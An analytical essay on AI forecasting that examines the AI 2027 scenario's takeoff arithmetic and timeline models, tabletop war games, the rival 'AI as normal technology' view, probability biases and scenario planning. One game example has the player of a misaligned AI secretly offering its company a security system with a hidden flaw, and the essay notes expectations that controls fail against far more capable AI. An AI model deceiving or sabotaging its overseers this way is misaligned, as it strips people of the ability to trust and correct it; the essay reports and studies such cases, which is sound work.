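A simple formula approximates their simulation. Suppose humans would take *Y* years to cross a gap, and the multiplier rises exponentially from *a* to *b* as the AI crosses it. The calendar time in years is then *Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*). With their median estimates, the formula gives the following results.

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
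| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

In total, 118 years of human research fit into about ten months. Each gap would take humans much longer than the last, but the multiplier grows even faster, so each takes less time than the one before. If the multiplier stayed at 5, the same research would take almost 24 years, and a superhuman coder in March 2027 would lead to superintelligence in late 2050 instead of early 2028. The takeoff in the story therefore requires AI progress to keep increasing the speed of research, because a constant speed-up, even a large one, does not produce it.

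So a lot depends on where the multipliers come from. A superhuman coder gets a multiplier of only 5, although it might speed up coding a hundredfold, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide which ones are worth running. Most of the gain comes from using chips better. When code can be written almost instantly, the company can give all its chips to its best project for a while, try ideas in smaller experiments and catch bugs before they ruin a run.

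To calculate the gain from the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined every employee working 30 times as fast. Each would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought, which they estimated would reduce the gain to a factor of 7. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. Then they roughly halved the result, because copies of one model share the same blind spots. This gave 26, and they settled on 25.

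The evidence behind these factors is thin. The factor of 7 relies partly on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because research at leading companies needs more computing power. The factor of 2.5 comes from asking eight friends with experience at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Another method, based on a survey of five people from leading AI companies, gave a multiplier of 24, but it uses the same 2.5, so it isn't fully independent confirmation. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried listing every source of speed-up and multiplying them together. They got 417 and set it aside because it felt too high.

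The human-only times are just as sensitive. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 19 years by assuming that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. Those five years raise the total from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so they apply that factor twice, which raises the total from 15 years to about 34, an increase of 19. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years, and the 3.6 months in the table would become 11.

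Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about all this. Their 80 percent range for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement. Sarma and colleagues complain that no independent group has validated the influential models in this field. The calculation shows that a takeoff within a year follows from assumptions that are not absurd, but it gives little reason to think a one-year takeoff more likely than a five-year one.

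### What supports the dates before takeoff

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the 2025 and 2026 sections largely by extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For example, OpenBrain's new data centres in the story can train a model with 10²⁸ operations, about 500 times as many as GPT-4 needed. They consider everything after 2026 much less certain, because AI then begins to change the trends. They think events in 2027 could plausibly run about five times faster or slower than in the story.

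The most important date is the arrival of the superhuman coder in March 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use two models, one of which extends the trend in AI's time horizon, measured strictly as the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. This horizon was 15 minutes in early 2025, and they estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about a month and a half of work, or roughly 250 hours. Reaching 250 hours from 15 minutes is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, which at a steady pace would take 45 months and end in December 2028.

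Both forecasters also gave a 40 to 45 percent chance that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last. Ten doublings would then take 29 months, which leads to August 2027. They reasoned that someone who can handle a one-month project is probably not far from handling a two-month one, while going from one day to two is a bigger step. But under this assumption, any number of doublings fits within 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so AI would reach even a thousand-year horizon by the end of 2028. The model therefore produces early dates almost regardless of how capable a superhuman coder has to be.

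The other model starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds time for what the test leaves out, such as very large programs and work without clear feedback. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported that a coding error had exaggerated the model's early speed-ups and shifted its median by about nine months. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the old model that month, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The story's date, however, had never been the authors' median.

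The story relies on games to work out what a president does after learning that a rival has stolen the country's best AI, because trend lines and simulations can't settle that question.

### How a tabletop exercise produces a story

In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as the US president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself. Each turn stands for a few weeks or months. Players negotiate, some of them in private, and tell the umpire what they will do. The umpire decides what happens, moves the clock forward and tells each player only what their character would know.

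In one turn, the company's player might secretly move most of the company's chips from serving customers to research, while China's player orders a cyberattack. The AI's player, who alone knows that the AI is misaligned, offers the company a security system with a hidden flaw. The umpire rules that the attack fails and that the White House hears about the chips from an informant. The president, who doesn't know about the flaw, then has to decide whether to confront the company. After several turns, the group has a timeline of events that no single author chose, and each player can explain why they acted.

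*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) compares fiction, expert books, surveys and group methods as ways of thinking about future AI. Fiction has to entertain, and single experts tend to predict badly because they see only part of the problem. Avin found workshops and role-plays perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic, use real data and combine several fields. This conclusion led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet and Baidu. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, a Cambridge research centre.

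Over four years and almost 200 hours of play, facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising. They found that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between countries or companies that had strong reasons to compete. The few actors with both the resources to change events and an understanding of the risks could do a great deal of good by funding safety research, or a great deal of harm by racing. Politics and economics outside the AI industry also shaped what happened inside it.

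The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times. Each game has 8 to 14 players and lasts about four hours. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 story, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team chose this date because it is the last point in the story that feels anything like a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not others. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a third world war.

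RAND uses a narrower design, in which players act as senior officials advising the US president on a single AI crisis and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Rich Girven reports 52 two-hour sessions across nine crises, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per session. RAND has also published results from four runs of the same crisis. Repeating a crisis with different people helps show which decisions follow from the situation and which from the players' personalities.

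These counts are not probabilities. If most games that begin with a superhuman coder end in superintelligence, that mainly reflects the starting point and the umpire's beliefs about how fast AI improves. The umpire also has to decide whether an alignment method works, even though nobody knows. Players may take risks with an imaginary country that they would never take with a real one, and they have hours to make decisions that would take a government months. Because the games share the same rules, thirty of them provide much less evidence than thirty independent observations would.

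AI 2027 is also somewhat circular, because the exercises that informed it start from a situation invented for the scenario. The games are much better evidence about motives. If players with different politics keep finding that they can't pause while a rival is two months behind, a writer has good reason to take that pressure seriously. The finding from Intelligence Rising that good outcomes need cooperation is useful in the same way, although a game about a race will tend to produce it.

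### The rival account: AI as a normal technology

In the same month as AI 2027, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay called AI as Normal Technology. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes them explaining that "normal" includes even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control.

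Their reason is that progress depends on use. Researchers improve a method, businesses try it, the trials reveal problems, and solving those problems leads to the next improvement. In the earlier example of the tax office, staff would discover the AI's mistake about pensions only after it had answered real letters, and the office would then need time to change its procedures. The argument therefore centers on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* traces this emphasis to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor see far more legal, practical and economic obstacles than AI 2027 does.

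The two accounts first disagree about how well test scores predict useful work. Both teams expect AI to outscore human experts on most existing tests within a few years, and both accept that high scores don't guarantee useful work. AI 2027 treats the gap between scores and useful work as small enough for some tests to show how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap is so large that people will still outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

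The most important disagreement is about what happens once AI can do AI research. In AI 2027, the multiplier on research speed climbs inside one company, long before most businesses have changed how they work. Slow diffusion can't prevent that, because OpenBrain doesn't need customers for Agent-4. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need the stronger claim that AI can't become generally capable in a laboratory alone, because it needs experience of the real world, and that this limits the pace. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, rejects such speed limits.

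Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is much more convincing for the story's claims about politics and business than for its claims about coding. AI research, unlike politics and business, produces plenty of feedback inside a data centre, since an experiment either improves a model or it doesn't. In November 2027 Agent-5 becomes better at office politics than any group of humans, mainly by learning quickly from the company's messages and files. This step belongs to the last gap in the table, where Kokotajlo and Lifland's own range reached a million years.

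The accounts also disagree about how fast advanced AI would spread. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow adoption for a long time. In AI 2027, the arms race overrides those concerns. Governments waive the rules in special zones, AI directs factory workers through their phones, and by the end of 2028 the zones in the race ending produce a million robots a month, about the same rate at which the United States builds cars. AI 2027 at least gives a reason for the haste, but that reason depends on the rivalry with China being as intense as the scenario describes.

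Finally, the teams disagree about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restrictions on what AI can do will help contain the risks even if alignment remains imperfect. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail against AI far more capable than the people watching it.

### What the two teams agreed on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop to look for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

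Much of the agreement between the two teams depends on a distinction between the AI of the next few years and "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When it automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so overall progress speeds up only moderately. They agree that the result would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. In late 2025, both thought it would probably not arrive before 2029, though the AI 2027 team agreed "only barely". They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, and that even at the end of 2029 it might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight.

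On policy, Kapoor and colleagues agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They want to keep current AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they think the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They also think rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and governments should watch for it. In AI 2027, secrecy allows OpenBrain to reach Agent-4 before the public has heard of it, so both teams want to remove a condition the story depends on.

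A government can adopt these measures without deciding which account is right. Longer-term choices are harder, because two theories that predict similar events for several years are difficult to tell apart until late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. When the joint statement appeared, the two teams were already working together on measurements that could show in advance which future is coming.

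## How likely a detailed story is, and what stories do to judgement

Detail helps readers of AI 2027 picture events and follow their causes, but it also makes the story less likely to come true. By the conjunction rule of probability, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), two things together are never more likely than one of them alone. In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal an American AI model in February 2027. A theft at some point in 2027 is more likely than one in February, and a theft at any time is more likely still.

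### When multiplying works and when it misleads

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. At 80 percent per step, it falls to about 11 percent. Most detailed scenarios contain far more than ten events, many of them less than 80 percent likely, so the chance that any one scenario comes true in full is close to zero.

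The calculation is valid only if each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In the tax office story, suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the ministry has to save money and a 30 percent chance overall that it drops the approval step. Multiplying these gives a 12 percent chance of both. But the ministry is unlikely to drop the step for any reason other than saving money. If there is a 70 percent chance that it drops the step when it has to save money, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent.

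The error can be much larger when many steps share a cause. Suppose AI progress has an 85 percent chance of being fast and a 15 percent chance of being slow, and each of ten steps has a 99 percent chance if progress is fast and a 39 percent chance if it is slow. Each step then has a 90 percent chance overall. Multiplying those chances gives a 35 percent chance of all ten happening, but the true figure is 77 percent, more than twice as high, because all ten depend heavily on how fast AI progresses.

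Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one story is also a poor guide to the likelihood of an outcome that can come about in several ways. If ten independent faults each have a 10 percent chance of ruining a plan, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. Shell's 1972 scenario got the date and immediate cause of the oil crisis wrong but its conclusion right, because the producers' interests could lead to a shortage in more than one way.

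So a critic who objects that AI 2027 has too many steps should count only those the conclusion needs. AI that greatly speeds up AI research counts, because the takeoff in the story cannot happen without it. The committee's 6–4 vote does not, since a 7–3 vote would lead to the same outcome. The critic should then ask how likely each necessary step is given the earlier ones, and what other routes lead to the same conclusion. Otherwise, almost any future can be made to look impossible by dividing it into enough steps.

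### Why details make a story more convincing

People often judge a detailed story as more likely than a vague one. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and chose whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

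Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to eliminate the error. When they reworded the plain option as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 percent of a new group still rated it less likely than the combination. When they offered a hypothetical $10 bet, the error rate fell to 56 percent. A majority avoided the error only among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, and 36 percent of those students still made it.

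Knowing the subject did not help much either. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 physicians short case histories and asked them to rank symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Most of the physicians ranked having both symptoms as more likely than having paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91 percent made this mistake.

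The experiments most relevant to scenarios test details that suggest a cause. In one, 58 percent of students wrongly thought that a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The error rate halved to 29 percent when the question was about one man's age and another man's heart attack. Both versions added the same condition, but only in the first did it help to explain the heart attack, and scenario writers spend most of their effort on explanatory detail of this kind.

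Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and their mean was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people first judge how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded, which is an easier question, and then don't lower their answer enough to allow for the chance that Russia does not invade.

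This experiment resembles reading a scenario, because neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could notice the contradiction. The two answers cannot both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further off. Perhaps the group that saw only the outcome didn't think of an invasion and guessed too low. The estimate also tripled from a very small number, and a probability that is already 40 percent cannot triple.

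Some psychologists object that people take "probable" to mean "plausible", and so give a sensible answer to a different question. But in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students bet on sequences of die rolls, and the word "probable" never appeared. With real money at stake, 65 percent still chose a sequence that could win only if a shorter one on offer also won. If readers do confuse the two words, scenario writers have a problem, because readers will think a scenario described as plausible is probable.

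In their 1982 essay *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky described the related habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can imagine events that lead to it. This habit favours outcomes that follow from a single plausible sequence of events. They note that people who use scenarios to estimate probabilities will tend to overrate a plan's chance of success, which needs a series of likely steps, compared with its chance of failure, which can come about in many unlikely ways.

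The bias can therefore make people too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI. A smooth story in which AI escapes control may seem more likely than it is, and so may one in which a treaty, an inspectorate and a good alignment method arrive in the right order. Disasters that would each require a different unusual accident probably get too little attention, because none of them makes a good story.

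### Experts who could imagine too much

Imagining several scenarios can inflate people's probability estimates, although in theory it should correct for the pull of a single story. In tests described in his book *Expert Political Judgment* and summarised by Econlib (2006), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and many paths for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 percent.

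The experts had raised their estimate for each future as they pictured it, without lowering the others. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 percent, but it would not restore good judgement. Suppose an expert gives an 80 percent chance that Canada stays together and spreads 78 percent over various kinds of break-up. The correction would lower the chance that Canada stays together to 51 percent, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

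The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for things that didn't happen. Accuracy fell most among foxes who were experts on the topic. Foxes are Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. They usually predict better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs did better because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

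The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the 158 percent total because it depends on what happened. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to score badly. If Quebec had left, the same exercise might have scored well. A total of 158 percent is an error whatever happens. The hedgehogs' resistance is not a skill worth copying either. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) found that experts who have strong theories and prefer settled explanations more often reject the idea that history nearly went another way. Such experts will be right whenever little changes, but they will be among the last to notice a change.

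A simple remedy is to add up the probabilities again after imagining each new future. The organisers of a later forecasting tournament taught people in one course both to think of more possibilities and to keep the total probability of mutually exclusive outcomes at or below 100 percent.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Vivid stories may also improve judgement. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Managers tend to be too sure of their expectations, and a story that makes an alternative feel more likely than it is can push them back towards reasonable doubt. By this argument, a story about a sudden takeoff may improve the judgement of an official who has never considered one, but worsen that of someone already preoccupied with the idea.

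Experiments have found opposite effects of scenarios on confidence. Schoemaker asked business students to predict figures such as a company's profit margin and to give a range around each prediction. After using scenarios, they widened their ranges, a sign of lower confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) had psychology students predict figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group that read none. The business students knew their topics better, and Schoemaker's study had no control group, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

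For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three one-day workshops at American transport agencies. Company executives, public planners and other specialists assessed investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each participant answered a questionnaire beforehand and studied one scenario closely with a small group. Then everyone met to compare how the investments had fared in the different scenarios.

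By the end of a workshop at an ocean port, almost 70 percent of individual judgements had changed, but average confidence had hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814 on a scale where 1 means certain. There was no clear overall change in confidence at the state transport department workshop either, as some participants had become surer and others less sure.

The participants' judgements also tended to shift to fit the scenario they had read. Phadnis and colleagues compared the port specialists' judgements before and after each studied a single scenario. When an investment was useful in that scenario, 63 percent of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, and when it was wasteful, 69 percent became less favourable. The specialists had been asked whether the agency should make the investment, not whether it would suit that particular future. Those who had been certain beforehand changed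 the smallest share of their judgements, 37 percent compared with 71 percent overall.

Comparing several scenarios made people more likely to choose options they could adjust later. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, from border crossings to highways. The least flexible strategy, which committed the money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent of choices, and a more flexible strategy rose from 12 to 23 percent.

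This is the best evidence here that scenarios affect real planners, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the scenarios and how much from spending a day discussing transport with other specialists. The organisers asked participants to look for investments that were useful across the scenarios, and the questionnaire pointed out which strategies were flexible, so some people may have given the answer they had been led towards. The federal result also rests on 351 choices by only 27 people, and Phadnis and colleagues tested the choices as if they were independent.

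None of these experiments measured whether the decisions turned out well. Phadnis and colleagues cite a survey in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but strong companies may have more time and money for planning. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the 'black box' of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, complain that most writers on the method assert that it works but rarely test how. There are enough reviews that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of reviews in *Futures* in 2023, but experiments are much scarcer. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, count 23 distinct ways of creating scenarios, few of which anyone has tested.

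A good warning may also fail to produce action. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) points out that countries failed to anticipate COVID-19 even though many reports and war games had described something like it. Wack had the same complaint about Shell in 1973.

The results carry over to AI only in part. Freight specialists know how ports work, and their scenarios changed the world around the ports without making that knowledge obsolete. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence, which may make people easier to sway, since the workshop participants who were certain of their opinions were the ones who tended to keep them. Most readers of AI scenarios also have no facilitator and no second scenario. They are like the port specialists before lunch, who had studied one future and were already judging every investment by it. Someone who has just read AI 2027 will probably see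 the value of protecting AI models from spies and may think retraining accountants is a waste of money. The same reader might think the reverse after reading Transformation Economy, the UK scenario of mass unemployment.

### The most likely year and the median year

AI 2027 also shows how easily readers misunderstand a date. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. At publication, 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50 percent chance, were somewhat later.

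The two differ whenever a forecast has a long tail. AGI cannot arrive before today but could arrive decades from now, and the chance of a late arrival makes the median later. The invented figures below illustrate this for a forecast made in early 2026.

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
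| 2028 | 14% | 40% |
| 2029 | 9% | 49% |
| 2030 | 7% | 56% |
| Later or never | 44% | |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. This forecaster could write a story set in 2027 and still think there was a 74 percent chance that AGI would take longer. A reader who took 2027 for the median would think the chance of AGI by then was 50 percent, almost twice the forecaster's 26 percent, and might call the forecast a failure at the start of 2028. The misreading is understandable, since the year is in the title and the story is described as a best guess.

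Writing a story forwards can also make its events come too early. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance of happening on schedule and a 20 percent chance of taking six months longer. The most likely single course of events has no delays. Its chance is 11 percent, while any particular course with one delay has a chance of less than 3 percent. But so many courses include delays that the median number of delays is two. A writer who picks the most likely event at every step will therefore finish a year before the median, unless some steps also happen early. This may partly explain why AI 2027 moves faster than its authors' medians, although they mention only the modal year in their own explanation.

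Neither date is enough for planning. A government that needs two years to set up an AI inspectorate should look at the right-hand column. If it considers a 26 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2027 too high to face without inspectors, it has to start immediately, even though the median is four years away.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

A full story is too specific to be given a useful probability, so forecasters have to ask about something broader or something smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the broader approach, asking an expert panel to consider slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. If panel members have to say which of the three will best match reality, each outcome counts towards only one, and the probabilities must add up to 100 percent. The UK's five scenarios overlap, so an outcome could fit more than one of them. However, progress may be rapid in programming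 and slow in robotics, and the institute's panel then has to decide which counts for more.

The smaller approach breaks a scenario into questions that somebody can settle. In an interview with Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis company, Tetlock described how the forecasting firm Good Judgment links broad scenarios to such questions. He gave the example of AI massively disrupting office work by 2040 or 2050, which he finds very hard to think about as a whole. Forecasters can more easily predict the answers to narrower questions, such as how many jobs there will be in radiology.

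The narrow question is useful only if its answer would change one's view of the scenario. Suppose a labour ministry gives the scenario of mass office unemployment a 20 percent chance. It puts the chance that hiring of junior accountants will fall by a fifth within two years at 60 percent if the scenario is under way and 15 percent if it isn't. If hiring does fall that far, the ministry should raise the scenario to 50 percent, because a fall with the scenario under way (0.2 × 0.6) and a fall without it (0.8 × 0.15) each had a 12 percent chance. If hiring doesn't fall that far, the scenario drops to about 11 percent. If the ministry had thought the fall equally likely in both cases, the answer would not have changed its estimate.

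Sarma and colleagues also propose asking conditional questions. An official who is told that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about how a particular policy would change that chance. Forecasters can instead estimate the chance twice, once assuming the policy goes ahead and once assuming it does not, and the official can compare the two estimates when deciding. These estimates are harder to check because only one of the two conditions will come true.

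*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined probability forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. The specialists' advantage depended on events that could have gone otherwise, since it would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and a nuclear war would have wiped it out. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose matters that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance, but AI has been changing much faster than borders do.

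This is much of the case for leaving probabilities out. Derbyshire and colleagues go further and argue that a probability is legitimate only where people can list every possibility, as with a die. The future of AI contains possibilities that nobody has thought of, so the list is never complete. Surveys of AI researchers give this argument some support. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart, and that asking about the same milestone in a different way can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A minister who sees only "2047" will not know how much the estimate varies. Probabilities can also defeat the purpose of a varied set of scenarios, since a busy organisation may prepare for the one marked 45 percent and ignore the one marked 10 percent.

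The experiments on judgement suggest that leaving numbers out also has a drawback. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, so readers have only the stories to judge by. A well-made chain of causes can then inflate their estimates, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul. Some guides advise planners to pick scenarios of roughly equal probability, but planners can hardly do this without privately estimating the probabilities.

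The incompleteness of the list is also less damaging than it sounds, because a forecaster can reserve, say, 15 percent for futures that nobody has described. That figure is a guess, but including it reminds readers that the list has a gap. Derbyshire and colleagues themselves accept that the range of possibilities is much smaller over a short period, which makes short-term forecasting more feasible. It is fair to ask a forecaster whether a company will report a certain level of automated research by next December, but not what the world will look like in 2040.

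Probability estimates are most useful for single steps in the next year or two and for broad outcomes that leave room for surprises, and least useful for whole stories. If officials write down the chance of the outcome alone, without the story's details, both before and after reading the scenario, they can see how much the story changed their estimate. Anyone whose estimate has doubled should be able to name the fact that justifies the change, or a route to the outcome they had overlooked.

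## Testing whether a good future can be reached from here

Probabilities help people judge what will happen, but anyone who wants a particular future also needs to know whether any path leads to it. A writer can easily describe a 2040 in which AI has cured most diseases, obeys its operators and makes everyone rich without showing how the world could get there. That future can be reached if each step on the way is possible and whoever must take that step has a credible reason to.

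Suppose the tax office from the earlier example wants to answer every letter within a day by 2030 and still catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes. These goals don't contradict each other, but to reach them the ministry has to pay twelve clerks for years to check replies that are almost always right, and it has a reason to cut the checks every time it sets a budget. The plan will fail partway unless someone changes the ministry's incentives, for example with a law that makes it publish the error rate.

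Staff, money and goodwill spent on an unreachable future can't be spent on reachable ones. But a future with low odds can still be worth pursuing. Suppose one campaign would raise the chance of an excellent outcome from 2 to 3 percent, and another would raise the chance of a decent outcome from 30 to 40 percent. The second campaign does twice as much good as the first if the excellent outcome is worth five times as much as the decent one, but only half as much good if it is worth twenty times as much. If no path leads to the excellent outcome, the first campaign achieves nothing, however valuable that outcome would be.

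People can also give up on a path too early. Suppose each of two governments would prepare for a treaty if it thought the other was at least 50 percent likely to prepare. If an analyst they both trust puts that chance at 10 percent, neither prepares, and the analyst seems to have been right. If the analyst had said 70 percent, both would have prepared, and the analyst would also have seemed right.

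In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) answers "Not with that attitude" to people who claim that America or China would never agree to slow down AI. He points out that in January 2020 hardly anyone would have believed that governments would soon respond to COVID-19 by keeping people at home for months and handing out trillions in cash. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) adds the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plan ready.

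This answer works only for some obstacles. A shock can change what governments expect of each other within weeks, but it cannot instantly produce a measuring device that nobody has built, or remove a conflict of interest that remains after both sides know the facts. COVID-19 is also a skewed example, since people remember the policies that seemed impossible but were adopted, and forget those that never were. A good test should therefore show what is blocking a path as well as how likely the path is.

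### Writing the story in which a policy works

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests that people who propose a policy test it by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it makes the world better. As they write, they keep asking what happens next and whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others do. If an actor could gain by doing something else, they have to write that into the story or explain why the actor doesn't do it.

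Asking what happens next quickly exposes proposals that are little more than pleasant phrases, which the AI Futures Project calls "applause lights". Someone who calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI, for example, has to decide which countries take part and what they vote on, and may find that they don't know.

The call to beat China to AGI has a similar gap, because winning the race does not settle what America should do next. The project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead while China rushed to catch up. America could attack Chinese AI projects, sell China the technology or just enjoy the economic growth, and these choices lead to very different stories.

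Bad analogies fail in the same way. One example is the argument that retraining is a sensible response to AI because displaced workers have usually found new kinds of jobs after earlier waves of automation. If AI does all knowledge work, former office workers will look for manual jobs, but there may not be enough of these jobs, and automated researchers may soon build robots to do them. Retraining might still work well in the UK's Augmented Growth scenario, where people remain involved in most tasks.

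Asking about incentives mostly exposes wishful thinking about other people. Someone writing a scenario with an international AI treaty may forget that countries that would otherwise race have reasons to look for a way out of the treaty. The AI Futures Project also suggests changing one assumption at a time, for example by supposing that alignment is much harder than expected or that the head of an AI company secretly wants to be a dictator.

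A policy can do well on both questions and still fail to address the main problem. The project's example is a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, such a law might have stopped some risky products early on, but it would do little to determine whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 with a Chinese rival close behind. The project accepts that liability may work against misuse, or help as one measure among many. It advises supporters of such a measure to ask how much they had to change the scenario they expected before the measure made a difference.

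One reader of the essay objected that governments often don't follow their interests, and cited tariffs and export controls that seemed to come from ego or whim. The AI Futures Project allows actors to behave irrationally if the author gives a reason. But an author who controls every character can always find a reason for the step the plot needs. Tabletop exercises help because each player looks after one role's interests and doesn't have to make the plan succeed.

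The AI Futures Project compares a story that passes the test to a builder's blueprint, which every bidder should have to submit but which is not enough to win the contract. It also admits that a story takes longer to read than a list of principles, draws readers into arguments about minor details and can make its author too confident. Failing the test is not conclusive either, because the author may lack imagination. Scenario scrutiny is therefore better for finding particular gaps in a plan than for deciding whether the whole plan is possible.

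### Working backwards, and assuming it happens soon

Backcasting starts from the desired future and works back to what must be true at each earlier date. The energy researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, and planners have used it mostly for energy and the environment. It suits goals that won't be met if present trends continue. For the tax office to catch the AI's mistakes in 2030, it needs clerks in 2029 who know what those mistakes look like. It must then start training them in 2028, and someone must ask for the money in 2027.

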